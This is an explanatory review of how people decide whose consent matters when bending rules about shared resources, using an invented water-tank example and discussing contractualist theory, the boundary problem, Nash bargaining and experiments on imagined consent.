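# How people identify morally relevant stakeholders in shared-resource decisions

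## The question, the terms and the main theories

A shared resource is something that several people use or depend on, such as a queue, fishery, well or parking space, where one person's use can leave less or worse for the others. Groups mostly manage shared resources by rules, and people often think that somebody may bend a rule if the right people would agree to it. The study of how people decide who the right people are draws on moral philosophy, democratic theory and moral psychology, which examines how people judge right and wrong. Philosophers have long argued about the question, while psychologists have said less about it. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues set out a broad theory of moral judgement as a search for agreement, and near the end they ask, "Who is in on the bargain?" They wonder whether children get a say when their parents settle who will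 pick them up, and whether other countries get a say when one country sets its carbon emissions policy. They leave the answer to future work.

In this invented example, some gardeners share a water tank and have a rule against drawing from it at midday, when it refills slowly and much of the water evaporates off the hot soil. Ana has started a job that takes up her mornings and evenings, so she wants to water at midday. Ben, who owns the tank and lets the others use it, would benefit because Ana would give him her evening turn at the tap. Carla, another gardener, cleans the filter every month. She waters at three o'clock and would find the tank lower than usual. Dora has no plot, but she lives at the bottom of the slope, where the overflow from the tank keeps her hedge alive.

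An affected party is anyone who would be better or worse off if Ana got her way. All four of them are affected parties, which is a factual matter. A stakeholder is an affected party whose interests the decision-maker ought to count, which is a moral matter. Somebody could grant that Dora's hedge will suffer and still hold that the gardeners owe her nothing. A stakeholder has a veto if nobody may bend the rule without their consent. Ben may well have one, since the tank is his. Carla's loss may deserve some weight even if she has no veto.

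People easily confuse being affected by a decision with being entitled to a share in making it. *Thesis Proposal Review*, a page from the philosophy school of the Australian National University, gives a counterexample that shows the difference. Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer will affect Sherlock, but he surely has no right to help make it. Similarly, if Carla's brother has bet on Ana's marrows at the village show, he is affected too, but few people would give him a say in the decision.

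Consent also comes in two forms. Actual consent is agreement that a person has given. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI systems might approximate human agreements, gives the example of a town with a ten o'clock noise ordinance. The host of a New Year's Eve party invites every affected neighbour, and all of them consent. Police officers who do not know this would reasonably enforce the ordinance, but someone who knew about the consent and understood the ordinance's purpose would have good grounds to make an exception. Imagined consent is agreement that others judge a person likely to give, though nobody has asked. A doctor may operate on an unconscious crash victim because the law presumes that the patient would say yes. If Ben is away at sea and Ana reasons that he would be glad of the extra turn, she is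 relying on imagined consent.

Imagining whether people would consent takes less effort than asking them, but Ana may be wrong about what Ben would accept. She may also overlook someone entirely, which matters more for identifying stakeholders. If Ana forgets to invite Dora to a real meeting, Dora may still hear about it and come, which can't happen if Ana only imagines the meeting.

### Who must agree?

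Most of the developed answers are contractualist in the broad sense, meaning that right and wrong depend on what the parties would agree to or could not reasonably reject. These views differ a good deal on who the parties are.

The broadest answer is that everyone affected by a decision counts as a stakeholder. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas looks for norms that people could accept in an idealised dialogue about their differences. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, lists him among the sources of a related idea in democratic theory, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it back to a maxim in the Codex of the Roman emperor Justinian that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. Warren explains the principle's appeal by arguing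 that a person should want a say in decisions that significantly affect her life.

In the tank example, this answer includes Ana, Ben, Carla and Dora, but it is not obvious who else it includes. The American political theorist Robert Dahl, whom many people credit with the modern version, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw problems with it. Decisions about schools and zoning affect the same city residents differently, so the electorate might have to change with every item on the agenda. Taxes burden some people more than others, which raises the question of whether those people should have more say. A friend in Latin America had also told Dahl, half seriously, that his people ought to take part in United States elections.

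Robert Goodin, another political theorist, accepts that kind of consequence. Fung and Gray report that he argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. Nobody can list the people a decision will actually affect before the meeting starts, because that depends on the outcome, which depends on who takes part. If the gardeners refuse Ana, Dora's hedge stays as it was, and the decision turns out not to have affected Dora at all. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, hold that any complete version of the principle has to choose between people who are actually, probably and possibly affected, and also between counting all interests and counting only especially significant ones. The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent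 one, and that on this reading the principle no longer marks off one decision-making group from another, which is what people wanted it to do.

Some of the trouble comes from taking "a say" to mean a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds of influence, such as the right to speak at a council meeting, or a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people's interests. They also describe versions in which influence grows with the size of the effect. For example, parents and teachers can join a school's Parent–Teacher Association, but other neighbours normally cannot. On such a version, Dora might have a claim only to a hearing. Saunders, in *Defining the demos* (2012), would leave the decision with the group but limit what it may do. The gardeners could then decide among themselves, so long as they did not cut Dora's overflow below some fixed level. Part of the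 reasoning is that democratic procedures express the agency of participants, and some who have interests, such as infants, are not agents.

T. M. Scanlon is the Harvard philosopher whose work gave contractualism its narrower sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he counts an act as wrong if it conflicts with principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. His view does not require anyone to have actually agreed to these principles. Anyone may object to a principle, but their reason has to hold up against the reasons of each other person, taken one at a time. If a principle burdens Carla, but every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else, she cannot reasonably reject it. Burdens are not added up across people, so many small complaints cannot outweigh one person's grave one.

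If Ana's seedlings will die without water, her complaint is probably stronger than Carla's about a slightly low tank. But Scanlon tests principles, not single trips to the tap. The gardeners have to examine something like "anyone whose job rules out the usual hours may draw at midday", and if half of them have such jobs, Carla's complaint becomes much stronger. Her reasons also need not concern water. The encyclopedia describes grass that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A principle that let a privileged racial minority walk there would not harm the grass, but the others could still reject it for the disrespect it shows them. Similarly, Carla could object if the gardeners made an exception for Ana only because she is the chairman's friend, even in a wet summer when the tank is always full. Someone who listed the affected parties by counting litres would miss this complaint.

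In a later paper, *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon says he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement between the affected parties. He thinks morality rests on the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. So Ben's refusal would not by itself settle the matter, and neither would Dora's failure to complain.

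David Gauthier begins from self-interest, in a tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes. On his view, as the encyclopedia presents it, morality consists of the forms of cooperation that self-interested agents find it mutually advantageous to join. People then count because of what they can offer or withhold. Ben has the tank, and Carla can stop cleaning the filter. Dora has nothing that the gardeners need, and they lose nothing by letting her hedge dry out. Scanlon objects that views like this one are not "interactive", because other people's reasons bear on what a person must accept only if she happens to care about those people or if their conduct is likely to affect her. Levine and colleagues, whose own theory leans heavily on bargaining, ask who has less bargaining power than an infant, and they concede that many people think basic rights belong even to those who have nothing to bargain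 with. Gauthier's answer looks harsh on Dora as a moral criterion. It may still predict rather well who gets consulted in a real garden, but that is a separate question, on which the philosophy has no bearing.

If a tank has an owner, many people's first answer would probably be to ask the owner. In some of the test cases that Levine and colleagues wrote for their 2025 paper, a rule protects someone's property, and the owner would consent to the damage because she ends up better off. By consenting, she waives her property right. The person who can waive a rule need not be the one most visibly bothered when it is broken. In another example from the resource-rational theory, a girl may slurp her soup in front of her disgusted sister but not in front of her impassive grandmother. At the grandmother's house, it is the grandmother, not the sister, who can tell her that slurping is fine.

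If rights decide the matter, Ana may water once Ben says yes, whatever happens to Carla's three o'clock session or to the hedge. This is a quick answer, but the difficulty is then deciding who has which rights. Suppose Ben promised Carla in the spring that the tank would be full at three. On the contractualist account, the promise binds him unless they both agree to drop it. Ben's permission is then no longer enough, because his promise gave Carla a veto that doesn't depend on her owning anything.

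### The boundary problem

The gardeners can't settle the list by voting alone, because they would first have to decide whether Dora gets a vote. That decision would already include or exclude her before the vote took place. An earlier vote on whether to let her vote would need its own list of voters, which would raise the same problem again.

Political scientists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had remarked in 1956 that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. In a paper on the *democratic boundary problem*, Arrhenius notes that scholars had written little about it before Whelan and Dahl. He also lists its other names, including "the problem of inclusion" and Goodin's "constituting the demos". The demos is the set of people entitled to take part.

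So the list has to come from some principle other than majority rule. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin compares the all-affected principle with two rivals. The all-subjected principle gives a vote to those whom a rule binds. At the tank these are Ana, Ben and Carla, but not Dora, who never draws water and so is not bound by the midday rule. The proximity principle gives a vote to people who live near one another, which would probably include Dora again. Goodin regards proximity as a stand-in for what he thinks matters morally, which is that neighbours tend to deal with one another more often, more deeply, over more kinds of business and with more certainty than strangers do. In a sufficiently closed community, all the principles pick out the same people. His example is Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, when, he supposes, its laws and policies affected nobody outside the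 country. The principles would also agree about the gardeners if the tank had no overflow.

Goodin cautions that principles of this kind settle who votes on the matters that people should decide by voting, but not which matters those are. This applies to small groups at least as much as to states. For example, a gardener might accept the all-affected principle for the tank's yearly budget and still think that Ben alone should decide whether to grant Ana's request.

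A modest use of the all-affected principle survives most of these objections. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire. When a decision seriously harms people who have no influence over it, that harm is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may lead to a different principle. Such harm would give Ana a reason to walk down the slope and look at the hedge.

### Imagining the agreement

These are all views about who ought to agree. What ordinary people do is a psychological question. Time is a large part of the difficulty for them, since people rarely hold a meeting about something as minor as a shared watering can. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux reviews the research on how people reason towards agreements without actually negotiating, and highlights virtual bargaining, universalization and "we-reasoning", in which a person asks what "we" should do instead of what "I"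 should do.

Virtual bargaining means working out what the parties would agree to by imagining the negotiation. A hungry office worker who knows that a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk can imagine what the colleague would say if asked for one. To do this properly for the tank, Ana would have to think of each person concerned, what each of them wants, and how each would fare if the talks broke down, and then imagine the conversation. In practice she will fill the gaps with reasonable guesses. The method suits a single unusual case, and experiments with one owner and one rule give it some support. But with one owner the parties are already fixed, whereas Ana has to decide who the parties are before she can imagine the negotiation.

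Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. One can of water drawn at midday makes little difference, but if every gardener drew water then, the tank might be empty by three. Ana can see from this that something is wrong with her plan without thinking of Carla in particular. Experiments on shared fishing grounds and similar cases suggest that many people reason this way. Universalization works to some extent without a list of stakeholders, but it still requires a decision about who "everyone" includes and for whom the result would be bad. Levine and colleagues write of the pattern of behaviour that "the relevant community" would prefer everyone to adopt. If that community is the gardeners, a dead hedge may not count as a bad result at all, although an empty tank would.

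Resource-rational contractualism is the theory that people approximate agreement with methods that take less effort, such as rules, and think more when the benefit justifies the effort. Levine and colleagues classify these methods by how a person finds the agreement and by what the agreement covers. A person can hold a real negotiation, imagine one, or reuse the result of an old one. The agreement can cover a single case, set how much weight each person's welfare gets, or be a flat rule such as "no water at midday", which takes almost no effort to apply but goes wrong in some cases that nobody foresaw. The theory predicts that people will drop the rule and think harder when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect that they would personally benefit from reopening the terms. At least the last of these conditions applies to Ana.

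The theory also suggests that people who understand how groups arrive at rules might find the stakeholders by reasoning backwards from a rule to the people it serves. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveller in a village where everyone may take as much water as they like from the near well but only one bucket a week from the distant one, or one a day if they are pregnant or ill. The traveller can infer that the distant water is scarce and that people prize it, perhaps because it is cleaner. The girl with the soup can infer that in her family the grandmother's wishes count for more than her sister's. A newcomer to the garden might likewise guess that the midday rule protects whoever waters in the afternoon, and so identify Carla as a stakeholder. Levine and colleagues present this as a prediction that still needs testing. Reasoning back from a rule also cannot identify people its makers overlooked,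 such as Dora if nobody thought of her when they wrote the midday rule.

### The Nash product

Economists have a way of making "mutual benefit" exact, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the baseline, meaning how each party fares if they reach no agreement and the rule stands. For any proposed deal, take each party's gain over the baseline. Every gain has to be at least zero, since a party who would lose does better to refuse. Then multiply:

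Nash product = (gain of party 1) × (gain of party 2) × … × (gain of party N)

The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. Levine and colleagues use ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another, to show how this differs from maximizing the sum. The sum is largest, at $20, when the second person gets all ten tokens, but the first person has no reason to accept that deal. The product is largest when each person gets five, which gives $5 × $10 = 50, although the sum is then only $15.

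What each party gets depends largely on the baseline, which is how they would fare if bargaining broke down. A party who would fare badly gets less under the bargaining solution. For example, a worker with no other offer may accept miserable pay and conditions and still count as better off than before. Many people find that wrong, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the plain bargaining account does not easily explain why.

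Now put invented numbers on the tank. If Ana waters at midday and Ben takes over her evening turn, Ana gains 6 and Ben gains 2. With only those two on the list, the product is 6 × 2 = 12, both are better off, and the deal goes through. Carla, however, loses 1. Once she is on the list the deal fails as it stands, because one of the gains is negative. Ana can rescue it by compensating Carla, in vegetables perhaps. Call the amount t, and suppose that it is worth as much to Carla as it costs Ana and that the swap with Ben stays as it is. Ana now gains 6 − t, Ben gains 2 and Carla gains t − 1, so the product is

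2(6 − t)(t − 1)

This is positive for any payment between 1 and 6. The two brackets always add up to 5, so their product is greatest when they are equal, at t = 3.5. Ana and Carla then gain 2.5 each, and the whole product is 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5. The difference between 12.5 and 12 has no meaning, because a product of three gains is not on the same scale as a product of two.

Carla loses 1, so a payment of 1 would have compensated her. She gets 3.5 because everyone on the list can block the deal, and someone who can block a deal can ask for a share of its value. The formula therefore has no place for a stakeholder whose loss counts but who lacks a veto. A gardener could sensibly think that Ana should compensate Carla for her loss and owes her nothing more, but the Nash product does not express that view.

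The formula also doesn't determine who belongs on the list. In the 2025 paper, Levine and colleagues define it over "N affected agents", so they start from the all-affected answer. That answer includes Dora. If she also loses 1 and Ana pays both her and Carla, the best payment is 7/3 to each, which leaves Ana with 4/3 from her original gain of 6. With six people in Carla's position, covering their losses would use up Ana's entire gain, and she would have no reason to go on. Including someone with no stake can also spoil a good deal, because that person gains exactly zero and makes the whole product zero.

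In the same paper, Levine and colleagues subtract a penalty for the effort of thinking from the expected product, so a laborious method such as a simulated negotiation is worth using only when it improves the outcome by more than that penalty. A longer list takes more effort to think through, which gives a hurried gardener a reason to shorten it. If Ana has left Dora off, the product Ana calculates will not include Dora's loss, so Ana cannot tell from it that the shortcut was a bad one.

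## Experiments on imagined consent: one owner and one rule

In the main experiments on imagined consent, the story names the parties, so participants don't face Ana's difficulty with the list. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) had people read about a man called Hank. A very wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the neighbour's house blue. Hank can accept, or he can refuse and leave everything as it is. An ordinary rule forbids Hank to touch other people's property, but the neighbour might not mind a blue house if he got a large part of a million dollars for it.

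Levine and colleagues made the story bizarre so that participants would have no ready-made answer. They propose that people answer by virtual bargaining, which here means imagining whether Hank and the neighbour would make a deal if they could talk.

### Offers, damage and payments

In the first study, 360 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read one of six versions of the story, with 60 people reading each. In five versions, the stranger offered Hank money: $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. In the sixth, the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son unless Hank did as he was asked. Participants then judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue, through pouring bleach on his lawn and painting over a mural by his daughter, to demolishing his house. For each kind, they answered yes or no to whether it was acceptable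 for Hank to go ahead. Afterwards, they imagined that he had done it and said how much money he owed the neighbour.

Another 100 people considered a version in which the stranger wanted to do the same ten things to Hank's own property, and estimated the smallest sum Hank would accept. Their answers varied widely, as one might expect, since owners may value the same thing differently. A mailbox, for example, may matter more to a man whose grandfather carved it. For each kind of damage, Levine and colleagues used the 90th percentile, a sum at least as high as nine answers in ten. They assumed that people judging Hank want to be fairly sure he could cover whatever the neighbour would ask.

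If people judge by imagined agreement, a larger offer should make the deed more acceptable, because it gives Hank more money to pay the neighbour, and costlier damage should make it less acceptable. Other accounts of moral judgement share some of these predictions. On a strict rule account, damaging someone's property is wrong however large the offer. A more lenient version adds that worse damage breaks the rule more seriously. On a welfare account, the deed is acceptable if it does more good than harm in total, no matter who benefits. On a preference account, it is acceptable if it suits Hank, who cares somewhat about his neighbour but more about himself.

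| Account | Larger offer makes it more acceptable | Worse damage makes it less acceptable | Payment owed to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | No | No | No prediction |
| Lenient rule | No | Yes | No prediction |
| Simple welfare | Yes | Yes | Any amount |
| Welfare, where extra money matters less to the rich | Yes | Yes | Half the offer |
| Preference | Yes | Yes | The cost of the damage, or the whole offer if that is too small to cover it |
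| Agreement | Yes | Yes | The cost of the damage, half the offer, or the whole offer if it is too small |

The yes-or-no answers can therefore count against the rule accounts, but only the payments can distinguish between the other accounts. The agreement account predicts that some people will think the neighbour would settle for the cost of repainting, while others will think he would hold out for half, since the deal cannot go through without him. The second welfare account also predicts an even split, because neighbours tend to be about equally rich. Levine and colleagues point out that, oddly, this account implies that Hank should share a windfall with his neighbour even if nobody had touched the house.

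Both the offer and the damage affected people's judgements. Levine and colleagues regressed the log odds of a "yes" on the logarithms of the offer and the compensation demanded, leaving out the threat because it has no dollar value. The coefficients were 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation demanded (both p < .0001). If these are natural logarithms, an offer ten times larger multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.4, and damage ten times costlier divides them by about 1.6. These effects are fairly modest for tenfold changes, and approval rarely passed 50% for any sum.

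The payments fit the pattern the agreement account predicts. For every kind of damage and every sum, many people said that Hank owed half the money. Others said he owed the neighbour the whole offer, mostly when it was too small to cover the damage, as with $100 for a demolished house. For offers of $10,000 or more, the remaining answers rose and fell with the compensation that the separate group had named.

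However, the payment question is about what Hank owes after doing the damage, and the analysis includes people who thought he should not have done it. Someone who thinks Hank wronged his neighbour can still think he should pay for repainting, as a court might order. So the payments that match the damage are not enough to show that people were working out the price of consent. The even splits are harder to explain as compensation for the damage.

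An earlier paper, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (2018), describes an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, and turns the idea into a formula. The probability p that someone finds the deed acceptable is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × compensation)))

Here β raises the compensation figure to allow for the neighbour's trouble and hurt feelings, and γ sets how sharply approval rises once the offer is large enough. When the offer equals β times the compensation, p is one half. Levine and colleagues convert both amounts from dollars to utility by raising them to the power 0.25, so $1 million is worth only ten times as much as $100. They needed some flattening because approval levelled off at around 60% however much money the stranger offered, then jumped above 90% when he threatened Hank's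 son. They arbitrarily valued the son's life at the equivalent of $20 million. The formula closely fits the group averages, with a correlation of 0.935, but people within those groups did not all judge alike.

### People who rejected everything

Levine and colleagues report that 59.7% of participants rejected every case they saw, as the strict rule account predicts. This percentage cannot refer to all 360 participants, because the 123 who remained after the researchers excluded the strict group are 40.3% of about 305. It seems to refer to the five groups that saw an offer of money. Among the 123, the effect of compensation was stronger, at −0.359, and the effect of the offer was weaker, at 0.0727, though still significant at the 5% level.

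The figure probably overstates how many people follow the rule whatever happens. Each participant saw only one offer, so someone who rejected all ten kinds of damage for $100 might have accepted some for $1 million. The regressions also suggest that fewer people rejected everything when the offer was high. Excluding people who gave the same answer every time should have made both effects look stronger. It did for compensation, but the offer effect fell by nearly half.

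The wording may also have produced some refusals. The yes-or-no question did not mention paying the neighbour, and this version of the story did not make him unreachable. A participant could reasonably have thought that Hank should go next door and ask. Levine and colleagues also suggest that some people may have imagined the negotiation and assumed the neighbour would be furious. Others, they suggest, may give great weight to keeping rules in general, because rules make cheating easier to spot and other people easier to predict.

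Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, examined whether the stakes determine which method people use. They gave participants a case they could judge either by applying a standard rule or by simulating what two people would agree to, and fitted models to each participant's answers. About a third of participants fitted a model in which people always apply the rule, and another third fitted one in which people always simulate the agreement. The remaining third applied the rule when the stakes were low and simulated the agreement when they were high. A model with the opposite pattern did not fit the data.

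This supports the resource-rational theory for about a third of people, fewer than one would expect if it were a general theory of moral thinking. Someone who applies a rule does not have to ask whose agreement would lift it. Most requests to bend a rule about a queue or a shared tap are low-stakes, so on these figures perhaps two thirds of people would settle them without thinking about the stakeholders.

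### Whose agreement Hank needs

Some of the studies varied the neighbour's role in the story. In the first experiment of the 2018 paper, 151 people each read one of three versions, all with $1 million at stake, and chose the most acceptable way for Hank to respond to the offer. He could accept and give the neighbour some of the money, give it all to charity, or keep it all, or he could refuse. When the job was to paint the neighbour's house, the most popular answer was to accept and give the neighbour some of the money. When the job was to paint Hank's own house, people tended to favour letting him keep the money, and very few thought the neighbour should get any.

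In the version with Hank's own house, the neighbour might be affected, since he would have to look at a bright blue house every morning, although Levine and colleagues say that he is clearly not an affected party. Participants weren't told whether he would mind. They either decided that this gave him no claim on the money or overlooked someone who may have been worse off. Either way, ownership seems to have mattered more than being affected, and why people see someone as an owner is a question for other experiments.

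In the third version, painters turn the neighbour's house blue by mistake, and a stranger happens to give Hank $1 million with no conditions. Hank does not need the neighbour's agreement for anything, yet about as many people as in the main version thought he should give the neighbour some money. But the sums differed, with nearly everyone proposing roughly the cost of repainting the house and hardly anyone proposing an even split. So a payment alone is weak evidence that people think someone has a veto, because they will also help a neighbour who has had bad luck. The neighbour's claim to half the money seems to depend on his being able to block the deal.

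The second study in the 2024 paper put two house owners side by side. Hank reads in the newspaper about Carol, whose house painters have accidentally turned pink. Later that day a stranger offers him $1 million to paint the house of somebody picked at random from the phone book. The name is Steve's, and Hank has never met Steve and has no time to contact him. Of the 163 people who passed the comprehension checks, 42.3% thought that Hank should accept and pay Steve alone, and 41.7% thought that he should refuse. Nobody chose to pay Carol alone, and 17 people wanted to pay both. Only 1.8% chose charity, which counts against a pure welfare account, since a charity could do more good with the money than Steve could. (The appendix prints the option of paying Steve twice and leaves out the option of paying Carol alone. This is probably a misprint, but if the survey had the same error, nobody could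 have chosen Carol alone.)

The purpose was to rule out a combination of the welfare and preference accounts, which together could explain all the payments in the first study. If Hank only cared somewhat about other people, he would have no reason to favour Steve over Carol, because both are strangers with the same problem. But Steve differs from Carol in two ways, because Hank needs Steve's agreement and also painted his house. On the common view that people should pay for damage they cause, Hank would favour Steve without imagining any agreement. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with one theory of anger, which predicts the same result because Hank would pay Steve to head off his resentment.

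The last two studies, 3a and 3b, come closest to isolating imagined consent, because they kept the damage and the money the same and changed the facts about the neighbour. He is on holiday and can't be reached for a week, but the stranger wants an answer today. Some participants read that Hank knows he is a very reasonable person who would probably agree, especially if he thought he would be better off. Others read that he is very unreasonable and incredibly protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if he thought he would be better off.

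In Study 3a, with 145 people, more participants chose to accept and pay the neighbour when he was described as reasonable, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Levine and colleagues repeated the study with 582 people and found a clear difference (χ² = 60.7). For the combined sample of 727 people, χ² was 62.5, which corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.29 between the description and the choice. They preregistered both studies, which makes this the most secure result in the series.

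This result shows that many people consider how this particular owner would respond, not just what a typical owner would want. It also bears on who has a veto. On Scanlon's view, only a reasonable objection can make an act wrong, so a refusal out of pure stubbornness should not count, but the participants gave it some weight. They may have thought that an owner is entitled to be stubborn about his own house, or taken "incredibly protective" to mean that the painting would upset him more than it would upset most people.

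The descriptions also told participants whether the neighbour would probably agree, so they did not have to work out his preferences, what he would ask for or how the talk would go. A participant who never imagined a negotiation could still read that the neighbour would probably refuse, and conclude that Hank should leave the house alone. The participants were mostly white English speakers who leaned slightly liberal, and Levine and colleagues limit their claim to their participants' culture.

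### Who is missing from the story

The experiments in Levine and colleagues' 2018 paper test how people infer the consent of somebody they already know to be an affected party. They do not show that people spontaneously work out who the affected parties are, although that was the paper's aim. The story mentions one neighbour and one piece of property, and the answer options include giving that neighbour some of the money, so even a participant who had never thought of him would see him there. In a footnote, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be clear who is affected, but they set the matter aside. In 2024, Levine and colleagues still listed it among the unanswered questions.

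The story includes other people, such as the stranger, who has a stake because he wants a blue house enough to pay $1 million for it. Nobody may need to imagine his consent because he actually gave it by making the offer. He can also look after himself, since he is rich and can walk away. But the welfare accounts leave him out too, and there his consent should make no difference. Levine and colleagues treat the deed as increasing welfare whenever the offer exceeds the cost of the damage. This counts the $1 million as a gain to Hank but does not subtract it as a loss to the stranger. The omission may be harmless if a very rich man hardly misses the money, or if he gets his money's worth of satisfaction. Still, it shows how easily someone can leave out a party, even in a theory that is supposed to count everyone.

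The answers also leave out the other people on the street. Some of them might hate the blue house or miss the tree that Hank cuts down. If he demolishes a house, they get the dust, and their own homes might lose value. Participants may not have thought of these people, or may have judged that the effects were too small to matter or that a person has no claim over what happens to someone else's house. A participant who wanted to pay the people across the road also had no way to say so, since the survey's questions covered only the neighbour. The answers cannot show which of these happened.

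Two children also appear in the story. The neighbour's daughter painted the mural that Hank might paint over, but the survey included no question about whether she would agree or what he would owe her. Her father apparently speaks for her. Hank's son has even more at stake, and the threat to his life raised approval of the damage above 90%. His interests clearly counted, but nobody needed his consent, so in this report's terms he is a stakeholder without a veto. Imagined agreement explains approval less well in this condition than in the money cases. The neighbour gains nothing from the threat, so if people imagine him agreeing, they must imagine that he does so out of decency.

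A better test of stakeholder identification would let participants name the parties themselves. Researchers could ask people to list everyone Hank should consult before showing them any options, and could vary whether another house looks straight onto the neighbour's. Even this method might not extend to long lists, because Levine and colleagues suspect that virtual bargaining works only for a small number of parties and that people turn to shortcuts such as universalization for larger groups.

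In a related criticism, Kuhlmeier and Dunfield argue in *The third axis* that the resource-rational theory starts too late, because people have to find reliable partners before they can make an effective contract. Choosing a partner is different from working out whom a decision affects, since an unreliable person may have a great deal at stake. But both have to happen before the bargaining, and in the Hank story both are already settled. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has difficulty explaining judgements about animals and future generations. Neither can take part in a negotiation, and it is unclear what imagining their agreement would involve.

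### Is imagined consent a kind of consent?

John Rawls derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin famously objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In Hank's case, the objection is that the neighbour has not agreed to anything. The fact that he would have said yes may be evidence that the painting is good for him, but it doesn't give Hank permission.

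How much this matters depends on what consent is for. Healey, in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, reports that philosophers most often explain consent in terms of autonomy. On this account, which he calls the Gate Opener Model, consent gives people control over whether others may act in certain ways. Healey thinks the model is inadequate, but if it is even partly right, imagined consent lacks something important, because the neighbour controls nothing when Hank only imagines his answer.

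In the 2018 paper, 24 people answered open questions about the blue house. About three quarters said that Hank should accept the offer, and 76% thought that he and the neighbour would reach an agreement if they could talk. Yet only 43% said that there was an ethical way for him to accept. One of the others wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that people can predict an agreement, approve of acting on it, and still have ethical doubts about it.

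Dworkin's objection does not refute Levine and colleagues' psychological claim, since people might treat imagined consent as permission even if they are wrong to do so. But it does point to a gap in the experiments, none of which includes a version where the neighbour has actually said yes. They therefore cannot show how much less weight people give to a good guess about consent than to actual consent.

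Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, give two reasons to expect a difference. People care about how others make a decision as well as what they get from it, and will often accept an outcome from a fair procedure that they would otherwise reject. Having a voice helps make a procedure fair. So the neighbour might have agreed to $5,000 if Hank had asked him, but might resent the same $5,000 when he comes home to a blue house.

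Their other reason is that people are bad at predicting agreement. Negotiators overestimate how strong their arguments are, how fair their positions are and how far others will agree with them, and they can still misunderstand each other after negotiating. Levine and colleagues recognise that someone in Hank's place, with $1 million to gain, might think, "I bet my neighbor wants bleach spilled on his lawn!" The participants in the Hank studies judged him as outsiders with nothing to gain, so the experiments probably show imagined consent working better than it would for a person with money at stake.

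### Agreements that people condemn

People often disapprove of deals that every party accepts, which counts against the idea that agreement makes an act acceptable. Besides the worker who accepts miserable conditions for lack of a better offer, Levine and colleagues mention consensual incest and eating certain foods, which some people condemn although nobody is harmed. They place such judgements outside their theory, but they also think many people are somewhat drawn to the view that any arrangement is fine if everyone involved agreed to it.

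In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory, and several press this point. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios built around bargaining solutions of the kind Nash described. In one, over 80% of participants judged the solution immoral, although no other outcome could have made one side better off without making the other worse off. In the other, the most common answer was that the solution was immoral. A different pair of scenarios might have supported the theory better, but these two are enough to show that people do not automatically approve of a rational bargain. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the theory lacks the standards of fairness people apply when one side of a bargain is much stronger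 than the other.

*When consent isn't enough* (2026) offers two explanations of why observers condemn exchanges that both sides wanted. Observers may judge the costs and benefits differently from the parties, or they may put a moral norm ahead of the agreement. The first explanation could matter for identifying stakeholders, because an observer might disapprove after counting people whom the two parties ignored. If she is applying a norm, her disapproval is not evidence of whom she counts.

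### Do people simulate a bargain?

A last group of critics accepts that people's judgements fit what the parties would agree to, but denies that people reach them by imagining a negotiation. One of the 27 commentaries is titled *Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process*. People could reach the same judgements in at least two other ways. Evolution may have given them intuitions that roughly match the results of bargaining, a view André and colleagues have defended. Or they may have learned an exception to the property rule, such as "you may do it if you leave the owner clearly better off". Someone who applied that exception would approve more often when the offer was high and less often when the damage was bad.

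Levine and colleagues' direct evidence about the process comes from the 24 people who wrote free answers. Of those who thought Hank should accept, 61% mentioned paying the neighbour before anyone had suggested it, and some described the conversation the two men would have later. But someone applying the learned exception would also mention payment. Another question told participants to imagine Hank phoning the neighbour, so their answers to it cannot show that people imagine such a conversation unprompted. The other studies recorded judgements and sums of money, which don't show how people reached their conclusions.

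Rival theories may also explain more than the comparisons suggest. Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues overstate how many judgements these theories fail to explain, and in 2018 Levine and colleagues acknowledged that both consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes) and deontology (judging them by rules and duties) could be modified to fit the Hank cases. The table uses simple versions of these theories. Levine and colleagues predict that more people will find it acceptable to break the rule if researchers encourage them to imagine the negotiation when they otherwise would not. Testing this could help decide between the theories, but in 2024 they described it as work still to do.

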